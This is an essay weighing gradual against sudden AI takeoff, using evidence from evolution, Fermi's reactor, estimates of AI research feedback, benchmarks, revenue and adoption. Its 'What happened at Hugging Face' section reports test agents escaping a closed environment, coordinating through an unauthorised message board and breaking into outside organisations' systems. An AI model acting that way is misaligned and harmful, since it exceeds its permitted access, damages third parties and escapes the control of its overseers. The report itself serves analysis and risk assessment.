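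The fossil record suggests gradual growth, at least in brain size. Hominid brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 today. Thomas Püschel and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the increase came from slow growth within species, with little sign of sudden jumps from one species to the next. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected in an ordinary primate brain enlarged to that size.

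There is also good evidence that people get many of their abilities from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were far better at learning from others. Communities also lose skills when the people who have them die. After an epidemic in the 1820s, the Inughuit of north-west Greenland no longer knew how to make kayaks, though they were no less intelligent than before. They went without kayaks until Inuit from Baffin Island showed them how to make them about forty years later.

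Stone tools suggest that culture took off fairly abruptly. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make tools from the last 3.3 million years. Until around 600,000 years ago, the most complicated tools took about seven steps to make, and later ones took up to 18. Paige and Perreault think people began at that point to build on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

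None of this refutes a core of general reasoning, because a brain could grow steadily and still become able to do something new at a particular size. The cultural account also has a threshold. A group's knowledge stays low if each generation forgets more than it discovers, but once the group discovers even slightly more than it forgets, knowledge can build up for as long as that lasts.

The two accounts differ most in what they suggest about AI. If humans pulled ahead mainly by gaining access to accumulated knowledge, AI has already had much of that benefit, because developers train language models on a large part of what people have written. It would have less left to gain all at once. If humans pulled ahead because of a better way of reasoning, an AI could train on everything people have written and still lack it. Tallinn thought the disagreement might depend on how long AGI would keep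 relying on human culture, and whether it would quickly work things out from physics for itself.

The speed of human evolution also suggests that the slope beyond the human level isn't extremely steep. Tallinn pointed out that natural selection would have rewarded an even cleverer species that made more copies of itself, yet intelligence stayed at roughly our level for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky replied that humans may not have got far enough for further progress to become easy, or that inventors may gain too little from their inventions for evolution to favour them. He added that humans building AGI may be what continuing down the slope looks like.

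Christiano thought the timing of humanity's takeoff fitted his own view quite well. By his estimate, humans were clever enough to take off over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution was taking to improve their thinking noticeably. If *Homo sapiens* had been much slower, a cleverer successor would have taken off first, and if culture could have built up much faster, a less clever ancestor would already have taken off. Cultural progress therefore overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. He likewise expected AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, and he asked why anyone would expect the crossover to wait until AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

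### The first nuclear pile

Christiano had also argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but he didn't think this implied years of warning. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which he said had been almost critical an hour before it became critical.

Enrico Fermi's team built that reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago, as a pile of graphite blocks in 57 layers with lumps of uranium inside. As in a bomb, neutrons from each split nucleus can split others. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. While k is below 1, every chain of splits dies out. On 2 December 1942 the team slowly pulled out the last neutron-absorbing rod. Each time the rod moved, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon the count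 kept rising, with k at about 1.0006.

Fermi's group watched the neutron count climb as they added layers to the pile, and they worked out in advance roughly which layer would be enough. The count climbs because, when k is below 1, each neutron from outside starts a chain that averages 1 ÷ (1 − k) neutrons in total, including the first. That is 10 neutrons at a k of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Someone who tracked only useful power would have had no warning, because the pile produced about half a watt on the day it succeeded.

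Crossing the threshold also didn't make the reaction fast. The neutron count doubled about every two minutes, which left plenty of time to push a rod back in. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 per cent, come out seconds or even a minute after the split. Without those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every second or so at the same k. How fast a reaction grows therefore depends on both k and the time between generations.

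### Ten rounds of improvement

The same arithmetic gives a simple model of AI research. Suppose researchers improve an AI system by one unit, and the better system then adds k more units of improvement in the next round of development. Each of those units adds k more in the round after that, and so on.

| Round | Gain this round, k = 0.9 | Total so far | Gain this round, k = 1.1 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
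| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 4.69 | 1.61 | 7.72 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 6.86 | 2.59 | 18.53 |

If k is 0.9, the gains shrink each round and the total never passes 10, while if k is 1.1, they grow without limit and round 50 alone adds 117 units. But after one round the totals are 1.90 and 2.10, and with any noise in the measurements nobody could tell which case they were in.

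Even when k is above 1, the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes. If k is 1.1, the gain per round doubles in just over seven rounds. That is more than three and a half years if a round is a six-month development cycle, or about a week if a round takes a day. The model also doesn't depend on a brilliant new idea arriving just as AI starts to speed up research, which was the coincidence Shulman objected to.

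In reality k would change as AI improved. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks it into parts that people could try to measure:

**k = (boost to research productivity × share of the boost that gets through) ÷ added difficulty of further progress**

Suppose a step in AI capability could make research 12 per cent more productive, but slow testing and review reduce the gain to 9 per cent. If the same step makes the next improvements 10 per cent harder to find, k is 0.9. A company that reorganised its reviews to raise the gain to 11 per cent would increase k to 1.1 with the same AI. The threshold therefore needn't come at any particular level of intelligence, and an AI system well short of AGI could be on either side of it.

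In Burtsev's basic model, spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing k. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI's improvements to itself are compounding, and a field that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary. The delay before an improvement shows up in the next system also limits how fast improvements can compound, just as delayed neutrons limited the speed of the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor.

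The threshold can also be hard to see because companies learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories yields 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain compounding gains alone. But if both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 units from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, so the pair has a k of 1.1.

Burtsev also shows how compounding could end. If one approach to AI has a limit, further progress gets harder near it and k falls back below 1. Gains could compound for a few years and then fade, until somebody finds an approach with a higher limit. His simulations illustrate these possibilities but don't forecast dates.

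Christiano himself expected rapid acceleration. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings would fit within a year, so physical limits would have to stop the series somewhere. He thought that GPT-3, with a little engineering, could in principle improve itself without people, but so slowly that its computers would break before it learned to repair them. To him, the important point was when AI improves itself faster than human civilisation can improve it.

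### How strong is the feedback now?

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much their own systems help with research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes staff copying short pieces of code out of early chatbots between 2023 and 2025. After that, the company's AI agents began to write and edit whole files. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in a research project, its model Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

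These last figures appear in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists who used such evidence to estimate whether AI progress could now accelerate by itself. They ask whether it would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. For that, the product of the following numbers has to exceed 1:

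**return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress**

They estimate the *return to research* by comparing two growth rates. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, so training to a given level of ability takes about a third of the computing power it took the year before. Research effort has also been growing about threefold each year, so the return is about 1.

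They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Going by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to continue, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 per cent per point.

To estimate how much extra effort each point brings, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. The economists think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and that even a correct figure would overstate the effect because research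 needs more than researchers' labour.

Anthropic's other statements support this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with what Anthropic wrote when it released Claude Opus 5 in July. The company judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that it fell below the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. An engineer can write code four times as fast while the whole research programme speeds up much less, if most of the delay comes from waiting for experiments to finish.

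The estimated strength of the loop depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates, including one of tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. The table uses their formula to calculate the loop's strength under each assumption, treating "twice as fast" as an upper limit and keeping everything else the same.

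| How much AI has sped up research | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff survey) | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times (Anthropic's August limit) | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Only the most generous combination of estimates exceeds 1. It can't be dismissed entirely, but anyone who raises the estimate of algorithmic progress should probably also raise the estimate of research effort, which would lower the result. The calculation also averages over more than a year in which AI was rapidly becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest points may have had a larger effect than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing.

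Two of the economists work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In a METR note (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Progress can be very fast even with a loop weaker than 1, because people keep adding researchers and chips. The calibration also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more computers, and the computers help produce better AI. Adding this loop could bring the total above 1 even if the research loop stayed below 1.

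### What could hold the loop back

AI can write experimental code quickly, but running the experiments still takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a thousand new AI researchers have to share the computers that served a hundred people, most of them will have to wait for computing time. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the nine economists, had earlier tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

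Better algorithms may themselves need bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training:

**capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T**

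With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody buys more computers. An AI that discovered much better algorithms would then have to wait for factories to supply more chips, so the first AGI could look unimpressive for years. But the economists give another possible reason for Gundlach's finding. Developers have had more computing power every year, so they may have looked mainly for methods that suit large models. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

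A slow step that AI doesn't speed up can also limit the whole process. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one of them. The total falls by at most half. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

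Easy improvements to algorithms may run out. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot helping with an apple harvest, and note that many people think current agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. Such a robot speeds up the harvest at first, but stops helping once the lower branches are bare.

METR tried to measure this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models a version from March 2026 that people had already optimised heavily, and let them spend up to $10,000. AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the contest. METR's test is hard because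 people had already found the easy improvements, but a self-improvement loop that keeps going has to find the hard ones too.

AI may also get better at improving AI without getting better at much else. A program can check within minutes whether a change made training faster, whereas finding out whether a drug works takes years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that an acceleration is more likely to start in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, than in abilities that matter across the economy. Such progress could push k above 1 while AI remained well short of AGI in Bensinger's sense. The narrow system might also find a way for AI to learn new subjects from very few examples. In that case, the years before AGI would look gradual in most fields, and the last step would be large.

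### The missing theory

Fermi could predict roughly when his pile would start because he knew that neutrons were the right thing to count, had measured them in a series of smaller piles, and had a theory that connected those measurements to a larger one. AI researchers have no agreed quantity to measure. When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress in September 2021, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Epoch's index is one answer, but it summarizes test scores, and nobody has a theory of what an extra point lets an AI discover.

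Cunningham and colleagues say that the science of AI capabilities is "in its infancy", and that people poorly understand the returns to intelligence and how AI systems differ from human researchers. They hope to avoid this problem by measuring the feedback directly, for example with trials that give some researchers a better AI than others. Such trials could show how strong the feedback is today, but predicting its strength in a system that doesn't exist yet would still require a theory, or at least a trend that continues to hold.

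For now, the estimates are too rough to say which side of the threshold the first AGI will be on. Fermi's team knew the same afternoon that the Chicago pile's k was above 1, though only by 0.0006. By contrast, estimates for AI research in 2026 range from about 0.3 to 1.2, and estimates of how many copies one company could run differ by a factor of ten thousand.

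## Have the general AI systems built so far behaved like early prototypes?

The answer depends partly on which event in AI corresponds to the first flight. In Cotra's account of Christiano's view, that event has already happened. She suggested AlexNet, and her list of poor early prototypes also included GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of OpenAI's current language models. Yudkowsky thinks the first flight will be AGI itself. Soares traced the disagreement to whether researchers already have the fundamental ideas they need.

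Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, is closer to Yudkowsky on this point. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he thinks language models are useful but will probably never bring the revolution their developers promised, though AGI could.

The choice of event changes what people should expect from AI today.

| If AI's first flight was | Years since then | Aviation at the same age |
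|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 14 | 1917: thousands of military aircraft, no regular airlines |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 8 | 1911: Italian pilots drop small bombs in Libya |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Nearly 4 | 1907: the Wrights have stopped flying and are looking for a buyer |
| AGI, still to come | – | Before 1903: gliders and airships |

If Christiano is right, AI should keep getting better at things people pay for, and the money spent on it should grow as it improves. AGI would come from a giant industry, and people might well argue about which model was first.

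Yudkowsky's view also allows almost all of this. He never claimed that AI couldn't improve steadily or make money before AGI, and he thought such facts were mostly unrelated to what happens when AGI arrives. Christiano predicted steady progress, so a few years of it support his view, but only modestly, because Yudkowsky's view allows it too. An AI that learns new sciences as people do would be much stronger evidence for Christiano if it were built by today's methods without a break in steady progress. A new idea that suddenly made today's leading models look irrelevant would favour Yudkowsky.

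### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra.

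Neither man defined AGI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had announced AGI twice before. In March he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test he didn't mention in September.

Marcus replied the same day, saying Huang had offered no evidence. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier drawn up ten tasks for a general AI, including mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. They proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two. But most educated adults couldn't write that screenplay either. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But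 It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

ARC Prize, which runs tests meant to measure the gap between AI and AGI, also declined to call Astra an AGI, although Astra had just done extremely well on the newest of these tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The test consists of small games with fixed rules and definite goals, which are very different from the open-ended problems people deal with.

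OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, but also suggested it was sort of here, or at least close.

Bensinger's definition is stricter than most of these because it requires an AI that can move into new sciences as people do. The best evidence that AI is getting close to meeting it comes from mathematics. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. If mathematicians confirm the proof, AI will have done original work at the top of one science. That wouldn't show that it can do biochemistry, where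 researchers can't check an idea with a computer-verified proof.

The argument about the word AGI slightly favours the gradualists, who expected that AGI's arrival might be hard to notice. This is weak evidence, though, because people can also be slow to recognise a real break from the past. In 1906, *Scientific American* still doubted that the Wrights had flown. Most of Astra's critics, by contrast, accept its test results and dispute what to call them.

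### The index that hardly moved

Following the same measure over several years is a better way to look for a break. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the broadest measure available. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
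| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, using data up to December 2025, Epoch dated the acceleration to April 2024. It found that progress had been about 90 per cent faster since then, at roughly 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before.

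Both sides can cite the change in 2024 as evidence. The top score began to rise nearly twice as fast around the time a new method arrived, and anyone who had extrapolated the old trend would have badly underestimated the models of 2026. But the index rose without a large jump. It gained 6 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December, which was about nine months of progress at the old rate in three months. By AI Impacts' measure, that put o1 about half a year ahead of the old trend.

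Astra was even closer to its trend. It came out almost 13 months after GPT-5, and at 14 points a year the index should have risen by 15 points in that time. It rose by 17, so Astra was about seven weeks ahead of the trend. That lead could easily be noise, because Epoch's 90 per cent range for o1-mini alone spans five points, or more than four months of progress.

The index is smooth partly because Epoch combines dozens of tests, and averaging many separate improvements tends to hide the sudden ones, as one would expect from Shulman's point about the law of large numbers. The index is therefore a good measure of whether AI as a whole has jumped, but a poor way to detect the sudden appearance of one important ability, which is what Yudkowsky's view is about.

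### Tasks that take a person all day

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 214 minutes. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months.

Progress has sped up on this measure too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to about 4.

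Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can't show whether the models released since then have kept to the trend.

AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a jump is of little use when progress is this fast. With a doubling every four months, the successor to a model with a 12-hour horizon would count as a jump only if it could do tasks that take a person more than a million years. A model one year ahead would have a horizon of about four days. That could already change what people use AI for, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a jump.

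Whether progress looks steady or sudden also depends on the scale. When Epoch AI tests whether AI progress has accelerated, it uses the logarithm of METR's horizon, which rises in a roughly straight line. On an ordinary scale, the same data look flat for years and then rise steeply. The logarithm is better for judging whether a trend has changed. But somebody who wants to know when AI will be able to do a week's work by itself cares about the number of hours, which can rise steeply even while its logarithm follows a straight line.

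### The test that went from nothing to 63 per cent

Scores rose much more abruptly on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test. A player gets a simple game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few moves they need. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve every game.

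When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In July ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at about 30 per cent. In September, less than six months after the test came out, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Astra has a second score, 99.9 per cent, from the same day. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Keeping the reasoning can make a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model in ARC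 Prize's published results got past the first level of one game, while GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both of these settings on.

So the models of early 2026 were probably better at such games than their scores of under 1 per cent suggest. But the harness can't explain the whole rise, because Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard one. ARC Prize got that score with reasoning effort set to maximum. At the low setting, Astra scored only 17.5 per cent, although that run cost more.

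A steady improvement in ability can also produce a sudden rise on a single test. The formula behind Epoch's index describes how this works:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how steeply scores rise as capability approaches that difficulty. If a test mixes easy and hard questions, a is small, because models learn to answer the questions a few at a time. If every question needs the same skill, a is large, and a model that lacks the skill fails nearly everything.

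If capability rose at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, it gained about 6 points between March and September. For the success rate to rise from 0.5 to 63 per cent in that time, a must be about 0.94, which means each point multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6.

| Points gained since March | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 6 | 59% |

By late July the trend would have added between 4 and 5 points, which gives a score of about 29 per cent, very close to Opus 5's. The curve fits less well in the spring, when the newer models scored slightly below the March record. The values of a and D were also chosen to make the curve pass through the first and last scores, and a single further point is a weak test. The companies may also have trained their models on similar games. Still, the calculation shows that the rise on ARC-AGI-3 needn't conflict with the smooth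 index.

The change is still real. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers had guessed that an AI might solve the games but would need many more moves than a person. They found instead that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

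Astra was still expensive to run. The run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried. The same money would have paid people to try about 2,000 games, far more than the test contains. Newcomen's engine was also expensive to run, though Astra's costs are likely to fall much faster.

Christiano expected to dismiss surprises like this one as not worth much money. Nobody pays for skill at ARC-AGI-3, and the test was only a few months old, so the rise doesn't contradict his claim about quantities that large industries compete to improve. But it shows that a fairly general skill, working out an unfamiliar set of rules, can go from nearly absent to better than most people within half a year. If original science depends on a skill like that, the broad index might give little warning.

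Tests of learning have had mixed results. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complicated board game to see whether AI improves with repeated attempts. The results suggested that AI still struggled to learn from experience, although Astra had not yet been released.

### Money, firms and jobs

Christiano gives most weight to money, and by that measure AI is no longer a feeble prototype. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of world output.

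No early aircraft company came close to this. In 1917, aviation was as old as AI is now, counting from AlexNet, and it depended almost entirely on armies. An airliner that could make money from passengers alone was nearly twenty years away. AI companies could also reach their customers much more easily, because those customers already had computers and internet connections, while the Wrights' successors needed airfields.

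Investment has grown too. Nvidia took in $96 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Roytburg puts the big technology companies' annual spending on data centres and equipment at about 2 per cent of US output. Christiano's picture of AGI as the product of a huge industry looks considerably more plausible now than in 2021.

The effects on other businesses are harder to find. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. That is fast for business equipment, but nearly four in five firms still reported no use. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use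 of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

McKinsey's figure doesn't prove that AI agents are useless to the firms that buy them, because the share of firms seeing any effect on profits can stay the same while the effects grow. But if agents were already doing large amounts of office work cheaply, more firms should have noticed it in their profits.

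Employment has changed mostly for the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread loss of jobs. This makes sense if AI can do the simpler tasks that firms used to give to beginners, though it is hard to separate AI's effect from other reasons for hiring fewer young people.

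Financial markets can show expected effects as well as present ones. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that the best place to look is real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates.

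Real interest rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of this to spending on data centres. Rates are still far below what he would expect if investors believed the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year. He also cited Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major AI releases. Investors seem to have found the new models slightly disappointing. They could be wrong, and Halperin himself thinks the next five years will resemble the dot-com boom at twice the speed.

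In a survey Halperin helped run, most groups, from ordinary people to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Even at its peak, between 1850 and 1870, steam added only 0.38 points a year to the growth of output per worker in Britain.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-developed explanation of why AI's abilities are so far ahead of its effects. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

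They divide the process into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train language models. Companies then turn it into products for particular jobs. Finally, people and organisations have to adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 measure only the progress of methods. The later stages depend on how fast people can change their habits, contracts and laws, and a better model does little to speed up those changes.

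In their example, factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The benefits came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings and retrained workers, and took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the delay will be longest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but researchers who examined it in use found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and produced many false alarms. Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to give such a system more responsibility.

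*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), a later essay by the same two authors, applies this to the first AGI. It argues that no particular level of ability will produce sudden effects, so a company's announcement of AGI gives other businesses and governments almost no guidance on what to do. The reaction to Astra fits this argument well. Two of the most powerful people in the industry declared that AGI had arrived, and Nvidia's shares fell by 2 per cent on the next trading day.

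Narayanan and Kapoor think that even an excellent AI would have little effect at first, because its users have to change. This differs from the usual argument about prototypes, which is that they have little effect because they barely work, like the Flyer. Bensinger's reply that a prototype's power depends on how intelligence works doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because they could accept everything he said about thinking and still expect the effects to take decades.

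Their prediction is also slower than Christiano's, since he expects gradual effects to give way to extremely fast growth.

### Can AI get around slow adopters?

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. The reply disputes the slow timetable for adoption partly because people had already begun using chatbots in medicine and law without waiting for their employers' approval. A doctor can get a second opinion by opening a web page, whereas a factory worker could not have brought in an electric motor on their own.

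The adoption figures partly support each side. Individuals took up AI very quickly, and OpenAI's revenue grew roughly tenfold in under two years. But firms are getting much less out of it than you would expect from the number of users, presumably because AI speeds up tasks like writing emails but not the approvals that hold up the work.

A more serious objection concerns work that doesn't depend on other organisations. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory on the day training ends. If the model can speed up AI research there, the company doesn't need hospitals or factories to change anything, at least until it runs short of chips. Later systems might then be good enough to do whole jobs with little help from the customer, just as a firm can hire an experienced accountant without redesigning its offices. The diffusion argument gets weaker as AI needs less supervision.

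### What happened at Hugging Face

Some effects of AI don't require anyone to adopt it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly closed environment escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part and had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April.

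Hugging Face hadn't bought anything or changed how it worked, and the agents weren't part of a product. The diffusion argument explains why a hospital takes years to use an AI well, but slow adoption doesn't protect a company from somebody else's AI. The break-ins also wouldn't appear in revenue figures or the Census Bureau's survey, so a forecaster who measured impact only by those would have missed some of the most important AI news of the year.

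The reported damage was limited, and poor security at the AI companies was part of the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor have long recommended familiar protections against accidents and misuse, such as monitoring and limits on what a program can access, and could reasonably say these incidents show the need for them. But the Wright Flyer couldn't have caused trouble for a company that had never heard of the Wrights, so in this respect the AI agents of 2026 were already more than weak prototypes.

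Revenue can also understate what AI can do because companies hold back some of its abilities, whereas the first aircraft companies had no reason to keep their best machines from customers. OpenAI judged that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it restricted the strongest of these abilities to a small group of testers. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that, on the day Huang announced AGI, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

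### Where the two camps agreed

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, roughly a system that can do essentially all human cognitive work. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

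This leaves the disagreement close to where Shah and Bensinger left it. The slow adoption of 2026 is a reasonable guide to what happens next if strong AGI is a long way off, or comes as the last of many small steps. If it comes soon and in one large step, the record of weaker systems in ordinary firms has little to do with it. *AI 2027* says it could come soon, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that very unlikely.

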